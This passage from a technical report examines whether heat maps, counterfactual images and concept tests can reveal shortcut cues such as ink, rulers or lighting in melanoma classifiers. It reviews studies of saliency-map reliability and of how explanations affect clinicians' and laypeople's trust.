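| Top right: rim of lesion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left: bare skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right: ink | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The bottom right corner of the heat map is by far the hottest area, so the shortcut is obvious. But the lesion has the same value as bare skin, even though the network found strong evidence there both for and against melanoma. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the lesion.

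Inception v3 averages each feature map into one number before its final layer. For networks built this way, the Grad-CAM weights are the final layer's weights, apart from a constant factor. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the map therefore correctly shows each position's share of the melanoma sum. The map is less exact about pixels, because each layer of filters widens the area of the image that can affect a position. Ink beside the lesion may therefore contribute to the value at a position over the lesion.

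The maps are also coarse. In VGG16, the network that Nauta and colleagues trained on images with coloured patches, the last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, which produces soft blobs of colour. A hair or a thin streak of pigment is much narrower than one position.

### What a location can and cannot reveal

Heat maps are most useful when the shortcut is a separate mark beside the lesion. If the hottest area is a corner containing only a sticker and bare skin, the sticker is the most likely cause, and a developer can remove it and score the image again. The surgical ink study also included heat maps, but the 41 extra false alarms are much stronger evidence that ink affected the predictions.

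Even a coloured sticker can be missing from a heat map if the developer generates the map for the wrong diagnosis. If a network has learned to treat these stickers as a sign that a lesion is benign, a sticker lowers the melanoma score. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the sticker doesn't appear on the map for melanoma. It would appear on the map for the benign diagnosis.

A cue that lies on the lesion is harder to find. Heat over a hairy mole could come from the pigment, the hair, a bubble of gel or the size of the lesion. Textures such as fine scaling or the grain of a cheap camera are also hard to distinguish, because they occupy the same pixels as the other features. A doctor who expects the network to use the lesion will probably find any of these maps reassuring.

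A heat map can highlight the lesion even when the network depends more on a colour cast, such as the tint of a particular lamp, because the cast is spread over the whole image. Suppose a network's melanoma score includes 5 times the average redness of a 299 × 299 photograph, plus 0.001 times the redness of each of the lesion's 1,000 pixels. If a different lamp raises the redness of every pixel by 0.2, the average term adds 1.0 to the score and the lesion term adds only 0.2. But each pixel's weight in the average term is just 5/89,401, or about 0.00006, so on a gradient map the lesion pixels are nearly 19 times as bright as the others.

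Even a heat map that correctly locates what the network uses cannot explain why the network uses it. Heat on sun-damaged skin, for example, could reflect a real risk factor or a habit of one clinic. Counterfactual images, the subject of the next section, at least show how the score changes when something specific in the image is changed.

A heat map describes the network's score for one photograph and doesn't show how it will score others, so it is hard to describe the network as a whole even after looking at many maps. If 2% of an archive's images contain a certain sticker, a developer who inspects 50 random maps has a 36% chance of never seeing one. The effect of a feature may also depend on the rest of the image, as with the unit in an earlier section that used ink only in dark lesions.

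### Maps that barely change when the network is destroyed

These limits apply even if a map accurately reflects the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether common maps do. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the first. By the end, this had erased everything the network had learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely.

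Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Guided backpropagation produces a gradient map but discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. Earlier theoretical work had found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so a clear outline of the object may reveal very little about the network.

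With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values became unrelated to the original almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still recognisable after several stages. The outline remained because the method multiplies slopes by the input. For example, four pixels with values 0, 0, 9 and 8 and random slopes of 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.4 give products of 0, 0, 4.5 and −3.2, so the object is still visible against the background.

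In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM again changed, while guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures very similar to some heat maps.

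Two of the most widely used methods passed, so this study doesn't show that all heat maps fail, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they do. Grad-CAM's pass was not perfect, though, because on one measure of similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, not that it marks the right pixels.

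*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the 2018 test's results depend on the images used. When each picture contained several objects and the label depended on only one, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. One failed test is therefore a poor reason to reject a method. The finding is less reassuring for melanoma, because most photographs of moles contain one prominent object near the centre. An edge detector would outline that object too, and the outline could easily be mistaken for a sensible explanation. Researchers still run the 2018 test on new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

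### Can a map reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by building networks with known shortcuts. They trained the networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class only. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained networks whose predictions changed to that class less than 10% of the time.

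They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table gives the results for images containing the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
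|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the network that didn't use the tag. Some of this similarity may come from the large blank areas that the maps share. Even so, heat on a ruler is weak evidence that a melanoma classifier uses rulers, because a map could highlight a ruler's sharp edges even if the classifier ignored them.

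None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Blur is the cue in the experiment most similar to the subtle equipment differences that Bissoto and colleagues suspected.

The researchers also considered a developer who has only images without the cue. For the hand X-rays, the maps from networks with and without the shortcut differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. But a developer normally has one network and no shortcut-free version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations expose unknown cues and argues that some explanations may be effective. It also compares networks trained with and without the cue, so it has the same practical problem.

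In the final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some of the classifiers had a shortcut, and the researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who received no explanation and 3 among those who received SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps may have made people more hesitant, but didn't lead them to reject the faulty classifier. The median was 2 only in the group that received both a warning and a concept test, a method described in a later section.

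The study included no skin images and did not test Grad-CAM, but its practical advice still applies to melanoma. Developers trying to confirm a suspected cue should use images that contain it and make the heat map for the diagnosis that the cue favours. To follow this advice, they must already suspect a particular cue, and heat maps were supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

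Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace the inspection of single maps with a statistical test called OSCAR, which compares three networks. The first is the network under investigation, such as one that detects a lung condition. The second is trained for the same task on data in which the condition is equally common in men and women. The third predicts the patient's sex. If the first network uses sex as a shortcut, the image regions that influence its predictions should resemble those that influence the third network's.

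OSCAR makes a heat map, by default with Grad-CAM, for every test image and every network. It divides each map into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid, and ranks them from most to least important. It then takes the median rank of each region over all images, which leaves one list of ranks per network. The main result is a partial correlation between the lists of the first and third networks, which removes whatever similarity the second network can explain:

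$$\rho = \frac{r_{13} - r_{12}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{13}$ is the ordinary correlation between the first and third lists, and so on. With invented values of $r_{13} = 0.8$, $r_{12} = 0.5$ and $r_{23} = 0.4$, the partial correlation is 0.76. Most of the agreement between the two networks would then be unrelated to the task.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, but not on skin images. They deliberately created strong shortcuts. Of 10,000 training photographs of faces, 4,975 showed blond women and 4,975 showed men who weren't blond, while only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who weren't blond. The chest X-rays had the same imbalance between sex and fluid around the lungs.

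| Images | Task | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Blond hair | 0.85–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | 0.76–0.92 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 |

As the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces. They got similar results when they repeated the face training with different random numbers, so the ranks are more stable than individual heat maps often are.

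They also tested whether the regions mattered by reducing the influence of those most associated with sex. For one network, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of faces from 21% to 75%, while doing the same with randomly rearranged regions left it at 21%. On chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by only four percentage points with one network and fell slightly with another. The locations were therefore much more useful for faces, where the signs of sex are concentrated in a few places, than for X-rays.

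Finding information about a cue inside a network doesn't show how much the network relies on it. A simple classifier could predict sex from a face network's internal values about equally well whether the network's training data were heavily skewed (AUC 0.98) or nearly balanced (AUC 0.97). Yet the network trained on skewed data was far less accurate for its worst-performing group.

OSCAR would be difficult to apply to most melanoma archives because it assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, whereas ink and rulers can appear anywhere around a lesion. It would work better for dark corners, and might also work better for the lighting in SLICE-3D, where every image is a crop around a lesion. OSCAR can locate cues that people can't see, but somebody would still have to suspect lighting, label the images for it and train two more networks. Even then, a high correlation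 would not prove that the first network used lighting.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

A heat map that does not reveal a shortcut might still help a doctor or patient decide when to trust a classifier's prediction. Xu and colleagues studied this in two online experiments, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians.

The public had to tell melanomas from nevi in clinical photographs. Each person judged 12 images, with melanomas and nevi, and light and dark skin, equally represented in the pool. The classifier was always right on 10 of the 12 and wrong on 2. Everybody answered twice, once with the classifier's advice and once without it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of advice:

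- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence
- the same with a Grad-CAM map
- the same with three similar training images that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with advice, still well below the classifier's 83.3%. Most of the improvement came from recognising nevi, so the advice did little to help people find melanomas. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

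| Advice | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the classifier was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the advice more often without helping them judge it. Adding Grad-CAM to the diagnosis made almost no difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. The overall differences between the four kinds of advice were not significant, but wrong advice did more harm with a written explanation than in its basic form, and that difference probably wasn't due to chance (p = 0.035).

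The written explanations could not have exposed a shortcut, because GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier reached its diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis from the photograph. When the classifier misclassified an unusual nevus as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the lesion didn't match. This explanation was plausible enough to persuade someone without medical training, and would have been just as plausible if the classifier had based its diagnosis on ink.

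Shortcuts make this worse because they can cause a series of errors. The classifier in the surgical ink experiment was right about only 46% of inked nevi. If people reacted to its advice as they did in this study, their accuracy on such moles would fall by about 4 percentage points when they saw only the diagnosis and 5 when they also saw a written explanation. In practice, they might notice so many errors and stop following the advice, or they might never learn which answers were wrong.

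#### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

The physicians had the much harder task of typing their own diagnoses for photographs of 34 skin conditions, mainly eczema, Lyme disease and two others, so the experiment provides little evidence about melanoma. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without advice and improved by 21.5 percentage points with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

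The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. At 11.5% accuracy, the physicians had very few correct answers to lose, so accuracy could hardly have fallen however often they followed wrong advice. The study also counts people as deferential if all their correct answers came on images where the classifier was right. A physician who ignored the classifier and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the classifier got wrong, and so could also count as deferential.

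The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the advice more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that experience helps, although the low starting accuracy makes it hard to tell how much.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) found in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* that good AI advice made clinicians more accurate, especially the least experienced. But faulty advice misled clinicians at every level, including experts. This is the more relevant result for melanoma because the experts were judging skin lesions, a task they were good at, so faulty advice could lead them to abandon correct answers.

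### Confidence without accuracy

Grad-CAM and written explanations were the only kinds of advice that significantly increased the physicians' confidence. Neither improved their accuracy more than the basic advice did, and the written explanations helped accuracy least, though that difference could be due to chance. One advantage of the written explanations was that physicians who read them were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. For the public, a written explanation of a wrong diagnosis had the opposite effect.

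In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that supported each diagnosis with features dermatologists themselves use and marked where these were in the image. Dermatologists trusted the classifier more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, than when they received its diagnosis alone. Their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate, a result that Xu and colleagues describe as matching their own. Extra trust is useful if the classifier is reliable, but if a shortcut has raised the score, the same explanation gives a doctor another reason to accept the error.

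In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the general case against relying on such methods. They argue that current techniques cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and they advise against making explanations a condition for using AI in clinics. They would focus on thorough validation instead. Their argument is close to London's argument about aspirin and has the same weakness.

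Some evidence suggests that heat maps can help. Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained people could use them to pick out the stronger of two networks even when both gave the same answers. However, that study used Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that later failed the random-weights test, so it is unclear what people were responding to. Tschandl and colleagues report more convincing evidence. Their maps showed that a network was using the skin around pigmented actinic keratoses, a type of sun damage that can resemble melanoma. Medical students who then learned to look for sun damage around the lesion recognised the condition more often.

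In that case, researchers had time to compare maps from many patients, form a hypothesis and test it on people. A developer can likewise test a suspicious hot spot by removing the artefact from the images and scoring them again. A doctor with one patient and one map usually can't run such tests, and is more likely to treat the map as a reason to believe the score.

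## Counterfactual images read by dermatologists

A counterfactual image is a copy of a photograph, altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. For example, the smartphone app Scanoma gave one lesion a score of 0.82, well above its threshold of 0.5. Researchers then generated a copy that scored 0.08, in which the lesion was paler and more even and the skin around it had fewer brown spots. The copy suggests that the lesion's colour and the number of spots affected the score, whereas a heat map could at most have marked the lesion and the spots. A counterfactual image can also reveal a change of tint across the whole picture, which a heat map would probably miss.

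The example comes from *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an audit of five melanoma classifiers in which two dermatologists described how such copies differed. The study later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), an announcement from the University of Washington's Allen School.

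### Training a generator against one classifier

The copies come from a generator, a neural network that takes a photograph and a target score and returns a new image. DeGrave and colleagues adapted an existing method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. The method divides the scores into ten ranges (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and the target is the middle of the chosen range. A target of 0.05 gives a more benign version of the lesion, and 0.95 gives a more malignant one.

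The classifier's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the generator to reduce a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{score}} + 3\,L_{\text{close}}$$

- $L_{\text{real}}$ is for realism. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs, and this term is high when it succeeds.
- $L_{\text{score}}$ is for reaching the target. The program runs the generated image through the classifier and measures how far the score is from the target.
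- $L_{\text{close}}$ is for closeness to the original. The generator alters a photograph and then has to change the altered copy back. This term measures how much the result differs from the original photograph.

Without the realism term, the generator might reach the target by adding faint noise that no dermatologist would recognise as a feature of skin. Without the closeness term, it could replace the mole with a different one.

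The earlier method gave closeness a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered this in stages to 3, because the changes were otherwise too small to see. How strong a change looks therefore depends on both this setting and the classifier.

Training also requires the slope of the score with respect to every pixel, so the researchers needed the classifier's weights. One of ModelDerm's image-processing steps had no usable slopes, so they replaced it with an approximation. The modified version's scores correlated closely with the original's (r = 0.96).

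### Leaving irrelevant features alone

In the earlier method, the discriminator compared each generated image with real photographs that had received a similar score. Suppose rulers often appear next to melanomas, so they are common in a classifier's high-scoring photographs even though the classifier ignores them. The generator could then add rulers to make its malignant versions look more like those photographs, and anyone viewing these versions would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses rulers.

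DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with all real photographs, whatever their score. They tested the change on a classifier that was unlikely to depend on red dots because its training images had none. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The generator altered the dot with the old discriminator but not with the new one.

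The researchers conclude that any feature that differs between the benign and malignant versions matters to the classifier, which is probably too strong. The new discriminator still favours realistic combinations of features. If dark lesions usually appear on darker skin in an archive, a generator that darkens a lesion may darken the skin too, even if only the lesion affects the score. The red-dot test is some evidence against this, because the dot also accompanied melanoma in the images. But a dot in the corner is easier to leave unchanged than the skin next to a lesion. In his dissertation, DeGrave describes several of the same findings more cautiously, as things the images suggest.

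Two other choices made the images easier to interpret. The dermatologists compared the benign version with the malignant version instead of with the original photograph, so a flaw the generator added to every image would appear in both. The researchers also changed the generator's network design, because the old one had failed to reproduce fine hairs. An audit with the old design could easily have missed an effect of hair.

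### Five classifiers and two readers

The audit covered academic networks and consumer apps.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reconstruction of the network of Esteva and colleagues | Clinical and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic network, with a later version approved in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
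| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic |

The researchers extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files. The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of a photograph, so each score took 720 network runs. The researchers instead trained a version with three networks, which had an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original. Developers of several other well-known classifiers refused to share the weights, and ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because they planned to sell it.

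The researchers took photographs from two collections, keeping only melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them. The 2019 ISIC competition set supplied 20,260 dermoscopic images, about two thirds of which had a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Fitzpatrick17k, a collection from online dermatology atlases, supplied 889 clinical photographs with less reliable diagnoses. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each collection, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

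The researchers kept a pair of images only if the two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible flaws. To compare the classifiers fairly, the study included a photograph only if its pairs passed both checks for all five. The final set had 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

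The same two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently and in random order. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then described every difference they noticed. They used free text until each had done 100 pairs, when the team turned the descriptions into a list of standard terms, to which the dermatologists could still add. A set of twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

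Both dermatologists also co-authored the study, so they knew its purpose. Hiding the classifier and the intended diagnosis should have prevented them from favouring a particular result for any one classifier, but they could still have paid more attention to features they already suspected, such as hair or lighting.

### What the dermatologists saw

The researchers counted how often the dermatologists noted each feature and in which version it was stronger. They linked a feature to a benign or malignant answer only if the dermatologists found it stronger in one version more than twice as often as in the other. For example, if 40 pairs had more hair in the benign version and 15 had more in the malignant version, the researchers would link hair to a benign answer. If the counts were 30 and 20, they would not link it to either answer.

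| Feature | Version in which it was stronger |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant |
| Irregular mesh of pigment lines | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil | Usually malignant, most prominent for SIIM-ISIC |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant for all five on clinical photographs |
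| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Hair | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones |
| More textured surrounding skin | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
| Redness of surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier and the type of photograph |

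The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in more than half of the pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier on both collections. Dermatologists also find darker lesions more worrying, and the next three features in the table are accepted signs of melanoma. This is evidence that the classifiers had learned something about the disease as well as about the photographs.

A classifier can make errors even when it relies on the same features as dermatologists. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular mesh of pigment. The dermatologists on the team would have biopsied it for the same reasons. ModelDerm made a stranger error when it classified a melanoma as benign. In the counterfactual image it classified as malignant, the lesion was paler and redder, and the surrounding skin had less hair. ModelDerm had never been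 trained on dermoscopic images, which may explain why it treated dark pigment as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

The classifiers disagreed much more about the surrounding skin than about the lesion. Some features of the surrounding skin could be legitimate evidence. Brown spots can result from sun damage, and DeGrave's dissertation cites evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around nevi. Hair and skin grooves could indicate where on the body a lesion is. But if a feature provided the same medical information everywhere, we would expect well-trained classifiers to agree on whether it makes melanoma more or less likely. The disagreement over brown spots suggests that at least some classifiers had learned a pattern specific to their training images.

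The disagreement over pink is easier to interpret. The tint often covered the whole image, as it would under a different lamp or with a different camera setting. DeGrave and colleagues consider dependence on such a tint almost certainly undesirable and suspect it came from differences in how clinics took or processed the training photographs.

The dermatologists' choice of the more suspicious image agreed most with Scanoma's, although other classifiers were more accurate. Their agreement with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images was worse than chance. So a classifier that agrees with dermatologists about which changes look worrying isn't necessarily the best at finding melanomas.

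### Changing the colour of real photographs

The generated images could be misleading if the generator had made a lesion darker and pinker at the same time. To check the effect of colour separately, the researchers changed the tint of real photographs without using a generator. They converted each of the 20,260 dermoscopic images to a colour system that has one number for lightness, $L^*$, and two for tint, $u^*$ and $v^*$. They then moved the tint of every pixel by the same distance in a chosen direction $\theta$:

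$$(L^*,\ u^*,\ v^*) \rightarrow (L^*,\ u^* + 20\cos\theta,\ v^* + 20\sin\theta)$$

Some directions make the image pinker, and others greener or bluer. After converting the shifted images back to ordinary colours, the researchers compared each classifier's scores for them with its scores for the originals. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores and Scanoma gave them higher scores, as expected from the generated images. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's scores. DeGrave's dissertation reports the same number of images and the same change.

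This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because it comes from a paired test on thousands of real photographs in which only the tint changed. A fall of 0.17 would lower a melanoma's score from 0.60 to 0.43, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. But the researchers chose the distance of 20 by eye, to be visible but still plausible, and a smaller shift would probably have had less effect. They didn't report how many diagnoses changed. Some lesions' scores could also have changed by more than the average, since a score already close to 0 can't fall by 0.17.

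The researchers didn't run a similar test for hair or skin texture because they had no reliable way to change either without changing something else. The evidence for these features therefore comes only from the generated images. Those images still suggest that some classifiers respond to hair, which a correlation in an archive can't show.

DeGrave describes a further experiment in which the researchers changed the brightness of photographs, but the results depended on how they changed it, so the effect of darker surrounding skin remains unexplained. In the generated images, the darkening sometimes affected only the edge of the lesion or an area of shadow, and sometimes all of the skin. Darkening across all the skin could represent a darker skin tone, a dimmer lamp or a shorter exposure, and nothing requires the generator to distinguish between these.

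The preprint suggests that this finding could help explain why classifiers are less accurate on dark skin, but the effect is in the wrong direction for DeepDerm and ModelDerm. If darker skin raised their melanoma scores, they should have caught more cancers on dark skin and produced more false alarms. In the DDI study, they missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. They may still respond directly to darkness, but something else must have outweighed that effect in that study.

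### What this kind of audit can miss

How often the dermatologists noted a change in a feature is a poor measure of how much that feature affects a classifier's score. They noted a pinker tint most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's scores changed most when the researchers altered the colour of real photographs. Dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the score and notice an obvious one that barely affects it. The count also depends on how many photographs contain the feature and how easily the generator can change it. DeGrave adds that the two dermatologists usually agreed on a feature's direction but noted it at different rates.

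The generators learned from ordinary archive photographs, so their images would rarely show uncommon features such as coloured patches or sutures. A classifier could therefore rely on one of these features without the audit revealing it. DeGrave also expects this type of generator to have trouble changing a lesion's size. If a classifier relied heavily on size, the generator might reach the target score by changing the colour instead.

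Removing poor images may have hidden other effects. If a classifier depends on a pattern that the generator imitates badly, the copies that reveal this pattern would have visible flaws, and the dermatologists would reject them before the main comparison. Because a photograph had to pass for all five classifiers, flawed copies for one classifier could also remove useful copies for the other four.

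The free-text descriptions helped the dermatologists report unexpected features, but only ones they could see and had words for. If the equipment differences that Bissoto and colleagues suspected include faint patterns of camera noise, two readers could miss that difference in a pair of images. They would then attribute the change in score to whatever they did notice.

The method also doesn't show how features combine, for example whether ink affects the score only in dark lesions. Outside researchers can't run the audit on a classifier whose developer keeps the weights private, which excludes many commercial products. The team chose the five classifiers partly because it could obtain their weights, so the results can't be used to estimate how common these dependencies were across the market.

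### A generator that doesn't depend on the classifier

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, a network that creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model had seven controls, one for each feature in a dermoscopy checklist, such as pigmentation or a blue-white veil. To test a feature, they moved its control from 0 to 1 while keeping the other controls and the starting noise fixed, then scored the resulting images.

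Training this generator doesn't involve the classifier being tested, so researchers can use the same images on many classifiers. The main test needs only the classifiers' scores, not their weights. But researchers must choose the features in advance, whereas DeGrave and colleagues' method can reveal a feature nobody thought to include, such as a pink tint.

Rahman and colleagues tested two types of convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on the 2020 ISIC images. The melanoma sum rose by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23 and would raise a score of 0.15 to 0.80. Scores also rose for all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, with the sum increasing by 4.01 on average. Changing only the overall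 colour also changed the scores of the ISIC classifiers they tested for this, and darker images generally scored higher.

These results support the main finding of the 2023 audit, but the pigmentation control increased the blue-white veil more than it increased pigmentation, as measured by a separate network trained to recognise the seven features. In a later analysis, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the effect, and pigmentation and overall colour accounted for more. But the measured features explained at most 29% of the variation in how scores changed, and the researchers hadn't identified what caused the rest.

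They also tested 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which should have learned nothing useful about the disease. Eleven responded more to pigmentation than to any other feature. Their average response was about a quarter of the average for the main group of real melanoma classifiers, after adjusting for how widely each classifier's scores varied. So some of the response to a darker lesion may occur because these networks are generally sensitive to dark areas. DeGrave and colleagues made no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect they saw came from training on melanoma.

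In an early check, about 80% of the generator's test images had overall colours outside the normal range of real photographs. The researchers traced this to the average colour of the starting noise, and correcting that average reduced the share to 7–13%. The images were also only 128 × 128 pixels, and no dermatologist examined them. They can therefore show that a classifier responds to what the control changes, but not whether a doctor would call that change abnormal pigmentation.

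Rahman and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Varshney and colleagues, who used a diffusion model to create counterfactual images for an ISIC classifier and derived concepts from the changes.

### Do the findings apply to classifiers in use in 2026?

The classifiers in the 2023 audit are several years old. DeepDerm copies a design from 2017, and SIIM-ISIC is based on a competition from 2020. Developers can also replace an app's network in an update without renaming the app, so the results for Scanoma and SSCD may not apply to the current versions.

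The response to darker lesions is the finding most likely to apply to newer systems. It appeared in all five classifiers on at least one type of photograph, and Rahman and colleagues found it again with different networks and a different kind of generator. We would also expect it from a classifier that has learned to recognise melanoma, since dark pigment is a real warning sign.

The findings on pink, hair and skin texture are much less likely to carry over in detail to other classifiers, because even classifiers from the same period responded in different directions. DeepDerm gives pinker images lower scores, but a clinic can't infer from this whether its own classifier will do the same, or respond to pink at all.

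Neither study tested PanDerm, the foundation model that came close to expert dermatologists in 2026. Its varied training images may have made it less dependent on any one clinic's lighting, but its accuracy dropped when it also received clinical photographs, which suggests that it is still sensitive to how people take them. Its developers could check its response to colour by shifting the tint of real photographs and running the model on them again, without training a generator or recruiting dermatologists.

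## Testing a classifier for named concepts

A concept test estimates how a classifier's melanoma score responds to a named feature, such as "ruler" or "ink", without editing any photographs. This is useful because many features, unlike tint, can't be added or removed without changing something else in the image. Researchers use example images to find how the network's internal values differ when the feature is present. They then calculate how the melanoma score would change if the internal values shifted in the same way.

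### Finding a direction for "ruler"

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To make one for rulers, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Collect images with rulers and random images without them. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 examples of a concept, and the images need not come from the network's training data.
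2. Run all the images through the network and record the values of the units in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. It places a flat boundary between the two sets of unit values.
4. Take the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the ruler images, and scale it to length 1. This is the vector $v$.

A CAV is an estimate, made from examples, of a pattern like the ink pair in the earlier example of superposition.

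The next step is to measure how the melanoma sum $h$ changes when the layer's values $f(x)$ for a photograph $x$ move slightly along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two units and the ruler direction is (0.8, 0.6). For one photograph, the slopes of the melanoma sum with respect to the two units are 0.5 and 0.2, so the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. For another, the slopes are 0.3 and −0.9, so the sensitivity is −0.30. The slopes differ between photographs because a unit's effect depends on the rest of the image.

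Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarises these results as the share of photographs of one diagnosis that have a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 melanoma photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept doesn't consistently raise or lower the melanoma sum.

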